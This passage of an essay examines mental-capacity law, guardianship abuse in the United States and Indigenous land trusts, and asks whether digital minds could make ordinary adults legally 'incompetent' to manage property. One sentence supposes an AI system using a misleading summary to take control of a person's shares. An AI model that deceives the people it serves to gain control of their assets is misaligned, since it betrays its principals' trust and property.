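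A diagnosis can work as a status test even where the law requires a different test. *Guardianship and the Fragile Promise of Protection* (Brooks, 2026), a newsletter for American judges, includes an interview with Michelle Harrington, who hears guardianship cases in Oklahoma County. In one case, an expert argued for appointing a guardian immediately because otherwise everyone would be back in court with the same problem in a year or two. Harrington objected because early dementia does not show that a person cannot run her own life today.

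Another of Harrington's cases shows how an outcome test and a functional test can give different answers. A woman had given a neighbour three cheques for thousands of dollars so that the neighbour's child could go to college. Her family thought the neighbour was taking advantage of her, and their lawyer said she might need the money for her own care. The woman said the neighbours were good people and she wanted to make a difference in the world. Harrington let the gift stand ("her money, her choice") after finding no evidence that it endangered the woman's care.

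Harrington's approach respects generous people, but it gives little protection against a skilled persuader. A woman whose neighbour has talked her into making a gift may understand it perfectly and give sincere reasons for it. A functional test measures her ability to reason and may not reveal who supplied the reasons, so courts need the separate law of undue influence.

Functional tests can also turn into outcome tests in practice. Assessors often demand more ability when a decision is riskier, so they may find a patient competent to accept an operation but not to refuse it. *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* discusses the philosopher Mark Wicclair's objection that this asymmetry is unacceptable in a judgment about ability, and responds with an analogy to arithmetic, where a correct answer is good evidence that someone can do a sum and a wrong one raises a doubt. The analogy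 works less well for gifts, because there is no correct answer to check the decision against. A widow who gives away her house may be assessed several times, though she would probably never be assessed if she kept it.

### The tests in England and the United States

Section 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, requires a court to assume that a person has capacity unless someone proves otherwise. The court may not treat them as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them have failed, and it may not do so merely because their decision is unwise.

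Section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* contains the functional test. A person is unable to make a decision if she cannot do any one of four things:

- understand the relevant information
- retain it
- use or weigh it in deciding
- communicate her decision.

The person only needs to understand an explanation suited to them, such as one in simple language or with pictures, and to remember it for a short time. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each choice and of making no choice.

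Section 2 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* also requires that the inability result from "an impairment of, or a disturbance in the functioning of, the mind or brain". Age, appearance or a medical condition is not sufficient proof. Coventry City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide for the public, says that everybody has trouble with decisions sometimes, and that the Act is for trouble caused by things like illness, disability, drugs or alcohol. Capacity is also specific to a particular matter at a particular time, so a widow may be unable to decide whether to sell her house but able to decide what to spend on groceries.

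Each American state has its own guardianship law. In 2017 the Uniform Law Commission published a model act, the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act (UGCOPAA), which Maine, Washington and a few other states have adopted. Under this act, a court can appoint a conservator if an adult cannot manage her property because of a limitation in her ability to receive and evaluate information or to make or communicate decisions. The limitation must remain even when she has suitable services, technology or people to help her decide. The court must also find that the appointment is necessary, for instance to prevent her from losing a significant part of her property, and that no less restrictive measure would be enough.

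The two laws protect owners in different ways. The American act requires "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities that an English court uses. But it doesn't require a diagnosis or any impairment of the brain. That difference would matter a great deal if healthy adults began to struggle with their finances.

### From petition to order

Suppose the widow lives in a state that has adopted UGCOPAA, and her niece discovers that the widow has given her neighbour $40,000. The niece petitions the court to appoint a conservator. She has to explain why the widow needs one and why something less drastic, such as a power of attorney, would not work. According to *Guardianship*, a brief from the US Administration for Community Living, a service provider or anyone else concerned about the widow's welfare could also petition the court.

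Someone hands the widow a copy of the petition and a notice of her rights. The court then sends a visitor, who interviews her, sees her home and reports to the judge. The model act lets states choose whether the court appoints a lawyer for anyone who doesn't have one, or only if the person asks, the visitor recommends it or the judge sees a need. The widow's lawyer must argue for what she wants, even if the lawyer thinks a conservator would be good for her.

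She can insist on a professional evaluation, in which a doctor or psychologist describes what she can and cannot do. This should be more useful to the judge than a diagnosis alone. Suppose the evaluation finds that she pays her bills correctly and knows roughly what she owns, but cannot keep track of her investments and forgets earlier gifts when the neighbour asks for another.

The judge ordinarily cannot hold the hearing without her. She can give evidence, call witnesses and question the niece. The judge may then dismiss the petition, make a single protective order (such as one blocking a particular transfer), or appoint a conservator with limited or full powers. On this evidence, a limited order could put the house and investments under a conservator and leave her in charge of her pension and current account. A judge who grants full powers must explain why a limited order would not be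 enough.

Limited orders are a response to the old legal tradition of treating competence as all or nothing. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* argues that such orders can give people more freedom without taking away protection they need. But writing a good one takes time. In a dispute over how far a woman could safely drive, her family proposed a five-mile limit. Harrington asked whether she wanted to go anywhere else, and learned that she drove further to buy fried chicken for her mother. The final order included a safe route to the restaurant.

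### Short hearings and doctors who disagree

Courts seem to have followed this procedure only loosely, although the best national figures are old. The *National Study of Guardianship Systems* (Lisi, Burns and Lussenden, 1994) found that judges granted about 94 percent of petitions, most hearings took less than 15 minutes, and only about 13 percent of orders were limited.

A high grant rate alone does not show that courts are careless. Families may file petitions only when a relative plainly cannot cope, and an unopposed hearing about someone with advanced dementia need not take long. The small number of limited orders is more troubling, because it is unlikely that nearly nine in ten of these people were unable to make any of the decisions at issue.

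The written evidence was often thin as well. Moye and colleagues (2007) reviewed 298 guardianship files in three states and found that clinical reports in Massachusetts averaged 83 words. Colorado, which had reformed its law most, had much fuller reports. Its judges limited the guardian's powers in about a third of their orders, while judges in Massachusetts and Pennsylvania rarely did. Other differences between the states could explain some of this gap, but the gap suggests that a statute's wording can affect what judges do.

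Doctors also disagree most about the people whose capacity is hardest to judge. Marson and colleagues (1997) asked five physicians to assess recorded interviews about consent to medical treatment. The physicians agreed 98 percent of the time about healthy older people but only 56 percent of the time about people with mild Alzheimer's disease, which was little better than chance. In a follow-up published in 2000, physicians who considered specific legal standards agreed about three quarters of the time. So clear criteria help, but a widow in early decline could still keep or lose her house depending on which doctor examined her. (Nobody should assume that agreement about money would be the same as agreement about treatment.)

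Wards seldom get their rights back. Brooks reports that courts in Virginia granted more than 4,000 guardianships between 2015 and 2021, and only 10 people had their rights restored. Many wards have conditions that don't improve, and the figures don't show how many applied for restoration. Even so, an error in the original hearing is likely to be permanent. About 1.3 million American adults are under guardianship or conservatorship, and their guardians control at least $50 billion.

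### Is competence relative?

All these procedures assume that some people are competent and others are not. In *Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded* (1979), the philosopher Daniel Wikler asked what could justify that division. His title uses the term common at the time for people with mild intellectual disabilities. Most of them can talk, work and make plans, yet others could stop them from signing contracts or controlling their own money. The usual justification was that they understood less than other people and would therefore harm themselves.

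But average people also understand less than gifted people, and they hurt themselves through decisions that a cleverer person would have avoided. Suppose ability runs from 0 to 100, with a mildly disabled man at 30, an average woman at 60 and a gifted woman at 90. If a gap of 30 points entitles the average woman to control the man's money, it also entitles the gifted woman to control hers. Anyone who rejects the gifted woman's claim cannot defend the average woman's claim on the grounds that the man is less able than she is.

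The natural reply is that competence has a threshold. Running a household might require an ability of 50, for example. The average woman meets that standard, and the gifted woman's extra ability doesn't help her with the task, just as a very strong person is no better at lifting a teacup. On this view, the man needs help because he cannot do the task, regardless of whether others do it better.

Wikler accepted that this reply avoids control by the gifted, but he asked why the threshold is at 50. The threshold depends on how hard people have made the tasks. If a society used simple contracts, forbade high-interest loans and let buyers cancel bad purchases, an ability of 25 might be enough, and the disabled man would be competent. If gifted people rewrote taxes, pensions and contracts to suit themselves, the tasks might require 75, and the average woman would become incompetent even though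 her ability had not changed.

The threshold is therefore partly a social choice. Simpler rules would let the disabled man manage his own affairs but might deprive others of useful loans and investments, while more complex rules would do the opposite. An intelligence test cannot settle whether a society may restrict people like him. Wikler concluded that this is a question of justice between those who gain from complexity and those whom it excludes.

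Wikler returned to the subject thirty years later in a book on human enhancement. In *Future Incompetence*, Hanson (2009) quotes his observation that people with mild disabilities may not seem dull on certain farms but do as soon as they move to a city, because the majority there "arranges society to suit themselves". Wikler then asked whether people with enhanced minds would be within their rights to take away everyone else's rights, presumably for humanitarian reasons. He answered, "In a word: yes." Hanson, an economist, challenges paternalists who think their superior minds justify running other people's lives to say whether they would let enhanced people run theirs.

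Some writers think thresholds are already rising. *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want* claims that advanced societies seem to need more and more cognitive ability to manage complex processes. *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* quotes the suggestion that people in a technologically sophisticated society might benefit significantly from a higher IQ, since a university education is said to take an IQ of 120. Neither claim shows that owning property has become harder. Someone without a degree can hold on to a house, and direct debits have made bills easier to pay.

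### Equal persons, unequal rights

Allen Buchanan's *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009) addresses a related fear, that enhanced people would matter more morally than everyone else. Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold with no higher moral status above it, so on his view enhancement could make people stronger or cleverer but could not make them count for more than other persons.

Buchanan's critics doubt that personhood is the highest moral status. Agar (2012) argues that beings with a higher status than persons are possible, and that it would be wrong to risk creating them. If one threshold separates persons from animals, a much larger difference in ability might create another above it. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, also finds Buchanan's response inadequate but offers a different answer to the fear.

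Equal moral status does not guarantee control over property, though. A ward has the same moral status as the judge but still cannot sell her house. Buchanan recognises that people of equal status can have unequal rights, so unenhanced people might lose some rights if society came to run on rules they could not follow. In earlier work on disability, he treated the choice of a society's main form of cooperation as a matter of justice, because it determines who can take part. People at risk of exclusion have an interest in simpler rules, and others in more productive ones. This is close to Wikler's conclusion.

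The most direct reply to Wikler is *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023). It argues that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict incompetent ones for their own good, but does not let enhanced people restrict normal ones. This would protect the average woman as long as "competent" keeps its present meaning. But if enhanced people can make life so complicated that normal people count as incompetent, the same argument would let enhanced people restrict them. Liberals therefore need a reason to keep the threshold for competence at a level that normal people can meet.

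The two standards might be combined. *Epistocratic Paternalism* suggests that knowing better is not enough to justify taking charge, but that taking charge is plausibly justified if one person's competence is low enough and the other would do enough better. This explains why a neighbour who is slightly better with money has no claim to the widow's savings. The combined standard is less reassuring when the other party is a digital mind far abler than any human. Such a mind would always do enough better, so the justification would depend entirely on what level of competence counted as low enough.

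### When contracts outrun their owners

Suppose that digital minds run the economy, and holding an ordinary share involves thousands of pages of contracts that these minds renegotiate every few seconds. A healthy 45-year-old shareholder cannot follow the contracts. A lawyer for a would-be guardian could argue that the shareholder fails the functional test. The information relevant to a decision includes its reasonably foreseeable consequences, and digital minds can foresee consequences that she could never understand or weigh. If better-informed buyers had already taken a quarter of her wealth, as in the example of the 100 plots, the lawyer could cite the loss as proof that she cannot manage property. The same argument would apply to nearly every adult.

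*Guardianship* (2026), a post on the blog art with code, describes a future in which people keep legal title to their wealth while AI guardians control it. To regain control, an owner must pass a competency test that includes making a profit while trading 100 times in a second and reading every law book in every jurisdiction. The post is not labelled as satire, but the tests are absurd, much of the text is AI-generated, and the appendices include one called "The Strawman" and another that argues the opposite case. The post makes most sense as a provocation about whether human owners would survive automation, and it is not evidence that anybody plans such a law.

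The paper's formal proofs add nothing to the argument because their conclusion follows from their definitions. They set the limit of human ability at 10, let the economy's complexity rise past 10, and define anyone whose ability is below that complexity as unsafe. The interesting assumption is that competence means being able to handle whatever the economy contains, because existing law does not define competence that way.

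Courts require much less. English judges require a person to understand the salient details of a decision, and under section 3 a simple explanation is enough. Patients consent to heart surgery without being able to follow a cardiology textbook. The shareholder might need to know only that she owns part of a company, that its value could fall, and that she cannot undo a sale. But if all she can grasp is that an adviser expects her to do well, she is in effect deciding whether to trust the adviser.

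England's rule on causes gives her stronger protection, because her difficulty would come from the contracts, not from an impairment of her mind or brain. "Impairment" ordinarily means falling short of how human minds usually work, so a comparison with digital minds would not make her impaired. Digital minds differ from the enhanced people in Wikler's example because they would not change the human average. If most humans had enhanced brains, the idea of a normal human mind might change too, and an unenhanced person could begin to look impaired.

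UGCOPAA lacks that rule, and a court might read "limitation" to include the ordinary limits of a human brain. But the act requires that the limitation persist even with technological assistance. A digital mind that can manage her shares can presumably also explain them to her, and the better it explains them, the weaker the case for a guardian. This holds only if the explanation is honest. A system could use a misleading summary to gain control of her shares without going to court.

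Human voters also elect the people who write capacity laws. Past guardianship laws took control from groups too small or powerless to stop them, but a standard that disqualified most adults would affect most voters. Voters could demand the simpler rules that Wikler described, such as by requiring every company to offer a class of share that an ordinary adult can understand with help. That might reduce efficiency, but people who live from what they own would have a strong reason to accept that. Voters could also abolish capacity tests, as the UN committee on disability rights already recommends.

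Elections would protect owners less if the threshold for competence rose without a change in the law. The legal test, "unable to manage property", could stay the same for fifty years while property became harder to manage. Judges would probably appoint guardians first for people with dementia, then for people with mild disabilities, then for people who had repeatedly lost money, and at each stage most voters would still consider themselves competent. In some American states, a guardianship order can also remove a person's right to vote. The second appendix to the blog post describes a trap in which people who can no longer follow the economy also lose the legal standing to simplify it.

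## How have guardians in the United States taken their wards' assets?

A guardian who controls a ward's property can sell her house, spend her savings and charge her for doing so. Some American guardians have stolen from their wards. Others have sold homes cheaply or charged high fees, often with a judge's approval. Nobody knows how common these practices are.

The National Center for State Courts (2018), a research body that works with state judges, gives the usual estimate of 1.3 million guardianships, with at least $50 billion of wards' assets. WAMU's *Local Spotlight* (2023) gives another common figure, 1.5 million. These numbers are rough because few states have usable counts, and other estimates of guardianships range from one million to more than three million. Dividing $50 billion by 1.3 million gives an average of about $38,000 per ward, but most wards probably have much less and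 a few have millions.

There is no national count of guardianships because state and local courts run them and the federal government doesn't regulate them. Many courts group guardianships with other probate cases or still keep the records on paper. *Guardianship Abuse and Fraud Data*, a federally funded study, describes states that cannot count their open cases. Abuse is even harder to count. Larin (2016), in *Elder Abuse*, testimony for the GAO, told senators that none of six states seemed to track it consistently. If a guardian steals from a ward, the court record may show only a charge of theft.

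### From a court order to an empty house

April Parks ran a Las Vegas business called A Private Professional Guardian, and much of what she did to her wards began with a valid court order. She often had 50 to 100 wards at a time, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Ex-Nevada guardian to serve up to 40 years behind bars* (2019).

Parks seems to have looked for people with money. Hasnain's *How the Elderly Lose Their Rights* quotes a New Yorker investigation of a 2010 case in which a social worker tipped Parks off about a 79-year-old woman with nearly $700,000 and no children. Parks phoned rehabilitation centres until she found the woman.

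The quickest way to get control of such a person is to file an emergency petition claiming that she will come to harm if the court waits for a full hearing. A judge can then appoint a temporary guardian before she knows about the case. UGCOPAA, the model guardianship act, calls for a hearing within five days of an appointment made without notice, but some states have allowed longer. By the time the ward can object, the guardian may already have moved her and taken over her accounts.

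The evidence supporting a guardianship can be very thin. *"Court guardians" kidnap old people, sell all their stuff* (Boing Boing, 2017) quotes the New Yorker on a 70-year-old former professor who became Parks's ward. A doctor had ticked a box to indicate that she could not attend her hearing but left the space for the reason blank.

In 2013 Parks knocked on the door of Rudy and Rennie North, a couple in their seventies who lived alone with a few hours of help a day. She told them she had a court order to remove them from their home, New Yorker reporter Rachel Aviv recounts in WNYC Studios' *Elderly People, Stripped of Their Rights*. Parks put them in an assisted living facility and, according to Rudy North's account in the Boulder City Review, soon sold nearly everything they owned. Moving a ward into a facility makes it easier to justify selling the house, because the house is empty and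 the facility has to be paid.

A guardian can also decide who visits the ward. At Parks's sentencing, a blind man said he had spent six months cut off from his wife, and a woman said Parks had separated her from her family and friends. A neighbour who wants a widow's savings has to lie or make excuses to keep her niece away, whereas a guardian may be able to do so by telling the facility to turn the niece away. The niece then has to go to court to see her aunt.

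Parks also made money by charging wards extra for visits to deliver holiday gifts, according to the Associated Press (2018). A prosecutor told the GAO that most financial exploitation by professional guardians takes this form, with charges for services that were unnecessary or never performed. Such charges are hard to disprove because the only other witness to a visit may be a ward with a poor memory.

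Parks faced more than 200 felony counts before she took a plea deal. In January 2019, a judge sentenced her to 16 to 40 years in prison. Her husband and her office manager also went to prison. The judge ordered them to repay almost $560,000, the Las Vegas Sun reported.

That sum is surprisingly small. Prosecutors counted hundreds of victims, according to the Associated Press' *Ex-Appointed Guardian Admits Exploiting Wards Of The Court* (2018), so the average is at most $2,800 each. Yet North said the guardianship cost him more than $1 million. He may have overestimated his loss, but restitution covers only what prosecutors can link to a crime, and a ward can also lose a great deal through fees and hurried sales that were legal.

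### Cheap sales in Miami-Dade

The Guardianship Program of Dade County is a non-profit that serves people who cannot pay a private guardian and have no relative willing to serve as guardian. Few of its wards own a home. When one does, the programme can ask a judge for permission to sell the home and use the money for the ward's care.

WLRN (2023), a public radio station, found that one company, Express Homes, had appeared in 14 of these sales over 12 years. In 2012 it bought an elderly couple's house for $52,000 and sold it the next day for $64,000. In 2013 it bought another ward's house and sold it the same day for $240,000, a gain of $50,000. In 2022 it bought a third house for $430,000 and sold it four months later for $695,000, and none of the gains from these three resales went to the wards.

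A buyer may resell a ward's house for more because it has improved the house, so a gain on resale isn't necessarily a loss to the ward. The $695,000 house had a new roof and other renovations, according to its sales listing. The company's lawyer said that it bought homes close to demolition at or above the market price, and that independent judges had approved every sale. The Miami Herald found that the company was one of several buyers. But renovation cannot explain an overnight gain of 23 percent. In that case the company presumably just found someone who would pay more, which was the guardian's job.

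The Miami-Dade County Office of the Inspector General's *OIG Final Audit Report* (2024) examined all 60 sales of wards' property from October 2017 to March 2023. Estate agents handled 48 of the sales under contracts that required them to put each home on the multiple listing service, the database that feeds the main property websites. They left out 16 homes but still earned $211,578 in commission on them. Investors already known to the guardianship programme bought 7 of those 16 homes (44 percent), compared with 19 percent of the homes the agents listed. Including purchases through intermediaries linked to one of these investors, the investors' share of the unlisted homes rises to 69 percent. In one sale, the programme accepted the only offer it received, which was 23 percent below the asking price.

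The programme sold eight more homes without an agent. Five of them went to three companies on its list of 54 potential investors, and one investor told the auditors that he was connected with all three. The auditors could not identify the recipients of most of the invitations to bid, because the programme had hidden their addresses and an executive said that he deleted emails.

Some buyers had links to the staff. The wife of one employee who managed property sales owned and lived in a ward's former home, and another employee's friend and business partner had bought a ward's home. The Miami Herald's *Florida’s elderly guardians operate with little oversight, ‘shocking’ state audit finds* describes a 2015 sale in which an investment company paid $125,000 for a ward's home and sold it weeks later for $149,000 to the girlfriend of the employee who had helped manage the sale. Both employees have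 since resigned.

The programme replied that every sale had brought fair market value. It said most of the homes were uninsured, so a hurricane during a long search for buyers could have left the ward with nothing. Seven of the eight direct sales were above the appraised value. The auditors agreed that the homes were typically in terrible condition, and they claimed only that wider advertising could have raised prices.

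A judge's approval does little to settle that dispute. The judge sees an appraisal and an offer, and the sale looks fair if the two are close, but neither document shows what other buyers would have paid if they had known about the house. Florida law doesn't require guardians to advertise a ward's home on the open market, though Linda Allan, a retired guardianship judge, told WLRN that they should always do so.

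### How fees use up $300,000

Suppose the widow goes into a care facility under a guardian's control and has $300,000 after the sale of her house. Each year her care costs $70,000, the guardian charges $18,000 and lawyers charge $12,000. At $100,000 a year, her money lasts three years. By then, without any theft, the facility has received $210,000, and the guardian and lawyers have received $90,000, or 30 percent of her money.

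Without the fees, the same money would have paid for about four years and three months of care. (Her pension and any investment income would stretch both figures.)

Some of the fees pay for necessary work. At $100 an hour, $18,000 pays for about three and a half hours a week, and somebody has to pay the widow's bills, deal with her doctors and file her taxes. A niece might do this for nothing, but a widow with no family would have to hire someone. However, the guardian who bills for the hours also decides how many the widow needs. Part of the lawyers' bill may be for asking the court to approve the guardian's fees.

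Resisting a guardianship can further reduce the ward's estate, because courts often let lawyers on both sides take their fees from it. If the widow spends $40,000 trying to end the guardianship and fails, her money runs out almost five months sooner. Selling her house for $40,000 less than it is worth would have the same effect.

Paying guardians from the ward's money also gives professionals a reason to prefer wards with money. Experts told ProPublica that private lawyers in New York frequently turn down people without substantial assets. Appointments to manage larger estates are valuable enough for judges to give them as favours. *Patronage Never Left* (Bragg, 2025), a New York Focus investigation, found that party officials and people involved in choosing judges were still receiving such appointments.

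### Why could Britney Spears not leave?

In 2008, the father of the pop star Britney Spears gained control of her personal and financial affairs through a conservatorship (Thompson, 2021). During the conservatorship, she released albums and performed for years in Las Vegas. In June 2021, she told the court that she had not known she could ask to end it. A Los Angeles judge ended it that November, after more than 13 years.

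Being able to perform doesn't prove that someone can manage a fortune, since a person might sing well and still give her money to anyone who asked. But most guardianships are limited by how long the ward's money lasts, and Spears's work removed that limit. The widow's $300,000 runs out after three years, and a private guardian then has little reason to stay. Spears kept earning, so her income could pay for the guardianship indefinitely, including the lawyers who argued for keeping it.

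She also had advantages that few wards have, such as fans who campaigned for her and, from July 2021, a lawyer she chose herself. Sara Abbott, a woman in Indiana whose guardian controlled her social security money, spent more than six years under guardianship before a judge released her in 2023. Both cases show how long a court order can last even when the ward objects, though neither is evidence of theft.

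### Accounts that nobody reads

A ward may never see her bank statements, so she may not notice when money disappears. Her relatives often have no right to see them either, so the court may be the only outsider who can check what a guardian has spent.

Ayudando Guardians, a non-profit in Albuquerque, managed money for hundreds of people with special needs. From November 2006 to July 2017, its president, Susan Harris, and its chief financial officer, Sharon Moore, moved clients' money into a pooled account and wrote cheques from it to themselves and their families. The stolen money paid for homes, cruises, a private box at a university sports arena and more than $4.4 million in credit card bills, according to *Albuquerque couple sentenced to federal prison in Ayudando Guardians case*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Mexico. Harris was sentenced to 47 years in prison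 and Moore to 20, and Harris's husband and son also went to prison. *Judge sentences couple to prison in guardianship fraud case*, from the Associated Press, put the fraud at $11 million and reported the judge's finding that it had left many clients destitute and homeless.

The thefts went on for more than ten years, although anyone who compared a client's account with that client's needs could have asked why the money was going into a pool. Harris had also falsely claimed, in a proposal to the state's guardianship office, that her son was a nationally certified guardian.

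GAO's *Guardianships* (2010) examined 20 closed cases in which guardians had taken a total of $5.4 million from 158 people. In 12 cases, the court had failed to supervise the guardian after the appointment. In six, courts had appointed people with criminal convictions or serious money problems to manage valuable estates. In one Missouri case, the guardian, a former taxi driver, embezzled more than $640,000 from an 87-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease and spent some of it on a Hummer. County workers found the man living in the guardian's filthy basement.

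GAO investigators also applied for guardian certification in four states using two fictitious identities, one with bad credit and one with a dead person's social security number. They obtained certification or met the requirements for it in all four. The GAO had deliberately picked states that did not require fingerprints or long training courses, so stricter states might have caught them.

Part of New York City's problem is that too few people oversee its guardians. ProPublica's *How One Woman Endured a Decade of Neglect*, published in March 2024, reported that the city had 17,411 people in guardianships and just over a dozen judges, or roughly 1,300 wards per judge. The judges rely on 157 examiners, who check the guardians' annual reports and have about 111 wards each. ProPublica found that examiners earn only a few hundred dollars a year per case. Their reports go to court clerks, whose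 numbers fell after budget cuts in 2011. Reviews can take years, and by the time one is finished, a dishonest guardian may have spent the money and the ward may have died.

More staff would not always have been enough. ProPublica also investigated a guardian who controlled the money and health care of more than 100 people over a decade. Others had raised concerns that she was using her position for profit, but the judges in those cases played down the concerns or overruled them. Judges may be reluctant to lose a guardian who accepts so many cases, because they need someone to take the next difficult one.

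Florida has a state office to supervise professional guardians. State auditors examined its work between July 2022 and January 2024, when it had 566 guardians registered, and the Miami Herald reported their findings in February 2025. The office's only routine check was an optional questionnaire for private guardians renewing their registration. Nobody verified or analysed the answers. A senior auditor compared this to pupils grading their own tests. An audit four years earlier had reached similar conclusions, and the senior auditor said the office was in some respects worse the second time. The department responsible for the office accepted many of the findings and promised a better system.

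### Honest guardians and missing rates

Most guardians are relatives, and most guardianships benefit the ward, according to Thompson. Some wards were losing money before they had a guardian. Senator Susan Collins, who led a Senate inquiry into guardianship, described a conservator who found that a pastor was trying to take a woman's money and assets. The conservator called the police in time to stop him. A guardian who charges $18,000 a year may still save the widow money if her neighbour has already persuaded her to part with $40,000.

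The known scandals cannot show how often guardians steal. The GAO, for example, chose its 20 cases because a court or agency had already found the guardian guilty or liable. The figure of 158 victims out of more than a million wards doesn't show that abuse is rare either, because the same report found that courts often fail to look for it.

Florida's figures come closer to giving a rate of misconduct. During the audit period the state disciplined 12 professional guardians, about 2 percent of those on its register. They had 28 substantiated complaints, 15 of them against one person, so a small number of guardians may do much of the harm. But because the office hardly checked anyone, the share of guardians who did something wrong could be several times higher than 2 percent.

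Relatives serving as guardians have also stolen from their wards, as in two of the eight cases that Larin described to the Senate. One spent her 83-year-old aunt's money on a friend's pickup truck, among other things, and told police she believed she was entitled to live off her aunt. Courts ordered the two relatives to repay a little over $30,000 each, while several of the professional guardians had taken far more. A relative usually has access to only one estate, but a professional may control dozens.

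The most important comparison is between the financial losses of people with guardians and those of similar people without them. Nobody seems to have made this comparison, and it would be hard to make because courts appoint guardians for people who are already in difficulty.

### Do audits, bonds and visits work?

Texas provides the best evidence on professional auditing. According to the National Center for State Courts, a state review of more than 55,000 guardianships found that over 5,000 wards had died without their guardians telling the judge, and that 40 percent of cases lacked required reports. Trained reviewers can therefore find problems that judges have missed, but the review doesn't show how much money they saved, since a guardian who forgets a report may be honest. The center has also worked with two courts on software that would monitor wards' accounts in real time and could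 flag a suspicious payment before the annual report is due.

A bond is a kind of insurance that pays the ward if the guardian steals. According to the Department of Justice, it is often the only way to recover lost money, but courts don't always require one. In the Ayudando case, insurance produced far more for the victims than the thieves' forfeited assets, which had brought in only $138,767, the Albuquerque Journal reported. The firm had a policy covering crime by its employees, but the insurer, Travelers, refused to pay. The federal government sued in 2022, Travelers agreed in 2024 to pay $4.9 million, and a court released the money for the victims in July 2025, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Mexico's *$4.9 Million Secured for Victims of Ayudando Guardians Fraud Scheme*.

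Insurance therefore supplied about 97 percent of the money recovered. The total comes to around $5,200 for each of the 969 victims, a little under half of what they lost if the $11 million figure is right. They waited eight years for it, even though the federal government sued on their behalf. An individual ward whose guardian's insurer refuses to pay would need a lawyer, and probably a new guardian, before she could sue.

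Florida's office for complaints about guardians received 174 complaints in the period the auditors studied, and often missed its own deadlines for starting investigations. State law also required the office to publish substantiated complaints on a website so that families could check a guardian's record. The site showed only 7 of the 28 substantiated complaints against guardians the office had disciplined, and only 2 of the 15 against one guardian. Families who checked the site could therefore have been falsely reassured.

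Larin listed visits to wards among the "promising practices", along with credit checks and reviews of guardians' spending, but gave no measurements of their effect. A visitor would probably notice neglect more easily than fraud such as an inflated invoice. In one of Larin's Texas cases, a professional guardian with more than 50 wards went months without contacting those in two facilities 400 miles from her home, and left them without shoes and clothing, which any visitor would have noticed.

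States have been slow to fund better supervision of guardians. ProPublica reported in 2025 that a task force appointed by New York's governor had recommended spending at least $15 million a year, which is still only about $500 for each of the state's roughly 30,000 wards. The state was then budgeting $1 million, for a telephone hotline.

If the guardian and lawyers worked the hours they billed, even a well-funded auditor would find nothing wrong with the accounts of the widow who lost $90,000 to fees. A bond would not pay her, because they would have broken no rules. To keep more of that money for her care, a court would have to cap the fees, find a relative willing to do the work unpaid, or decide that she did not need a guardian.

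## What happened when governments held Indigenous people's money?

Governments in the United States and Australia took control of Indigenous people's property on the grounds that its owners could not yet manage it. They did this to whole populations, whereas American guardianship courts consider wards one at a time. Both countries later paid large settlements to people whose money officials could not account for.

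### How protected land became taxable land

In the late nineteenth century the United States began dividing tribal reservations into parcels for individual members. The *Act of February 8, 1887*, usually called the General Allotment Act, required the government to hold each parcel in trust for 25 years and then give the owner full title. Until then the owner paid no tax on the land and could not sell, lease or mortgage it without official approval. Lawyers call a legal limit on selling, giving away or pledging property a restraint on alienation.

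Native American landholdings fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*. Much of that loss happened because, once each member of a tribe had a parcel, the government treated the remaining land as surplus and opened it to settlers, regardless of anyone's competence.

The Burke Act of 1906 created another way to lose land by letting the Secretary of the Interior end the trust early for anyone he judged competent. He did this by issuing a "fee patent", a deed without restrictions, which let the owner sell or mortgage the land and the county tax it. McMillen (2025), in *I Didn't Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing*, counts more than 32,000 of these deeds between 1906 and 1920, covering 4.2 million acres. That is less than a twentieth of the 90 million acres lost by 1934, but the Indian Office, the federal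 agency that supervised reservations, found in 1908 that 60 percent of the people who had received the deeds had already lost their land.

Some owners sold willingly, and land dealers cheated others. Many lost their land because of taxes. Suppose an owner grows enough to eat but earns almost no cash, and the county charges her $40 a year in tax. If she cannot pay and the county adds 18 percent interest, the rate at one Oklahoma agency, she owes about $286 after five years. She can mortgage the land to pay the bill, but then she has to repay the lender as well as pay next year's tax. If she does not pay the bill, the county sells the land. In 1928, a Kiowa woman named Tsomah said that she had not wanted the deed, had no money for the taxes, and sold her land to pay what she owed.

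### How officials decided who was competent

Franklin Lane, who became Secretary of the Interior in 1913, wanted to end federal supervision quickly. From 1915 he sent competency commissions to the reservations to find people who could manage without it. *Competency Commissions and Indian Land Policy, 1913-1920* (McDonnell, 1981) reports that their general criteria were literacy and self-sufficiency, but that one commissioner spent 15 to 30 minutes on an ordinary case and sometimes heard 20 to 25 in a day. One commission issued a deed to Rush Roberts, president of the Pawnee tribal council, even though he had told it through an interpreter that he could not read, write or speak English and did not want a deed.

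Lane also designed a ceremony for handing over the deeds. Each new owner shot an arrow to mark the end of his Indian way of life, put his hands on a plough, and received a purse to remind him to save. Before the first ceremony, on the Yankton reservation in 1916, Lane learned that many of the people due to receive deeds had already agreed to sell their land. He withdrew 25 names and gave deeds to about 200 others.

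In 1917 the Indian Office largely stopped deciding case by case and relied on ancestry instead. It announced that everyone with half or less Indian blood would receive a fee patent, whether they wanted one or not. It issued more than 17,000 patents in the next few years, more than in the previous decade.

Officials had trouble deciding what it meant when someone refused a deed. Leo Sampson and Allen Patawa, two Umatilla men in Oregon, asked Lane not to give them deeds because they expected to lose the land if they had the power to sell it. Lane replied that the commission had found them competent. The views of two other officials, taken together, implied that only people who did not want deeds should receive them. The superintendent on the Coeur d'Alene reservation in Idaho took refusal itself as a sign of competence. The agent at Crow Creek had argued in 1912 that asking for a deed was evidence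 of incompetence, since an owner could use trust land in the same ways without paying tax.

A functional test should have asked whether Patawa understood what a deed would let him do and what it might cost him. He plainly did, and he chose to keep the restraint. The commissions used his ability to decide as a reason to overrule his decision. (How far competence depends on the abilities of other people is a separate question, but these officials never allowed for the possibility that a capable person might want protection.)

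### Did accepting a deed mean agreeing to it?

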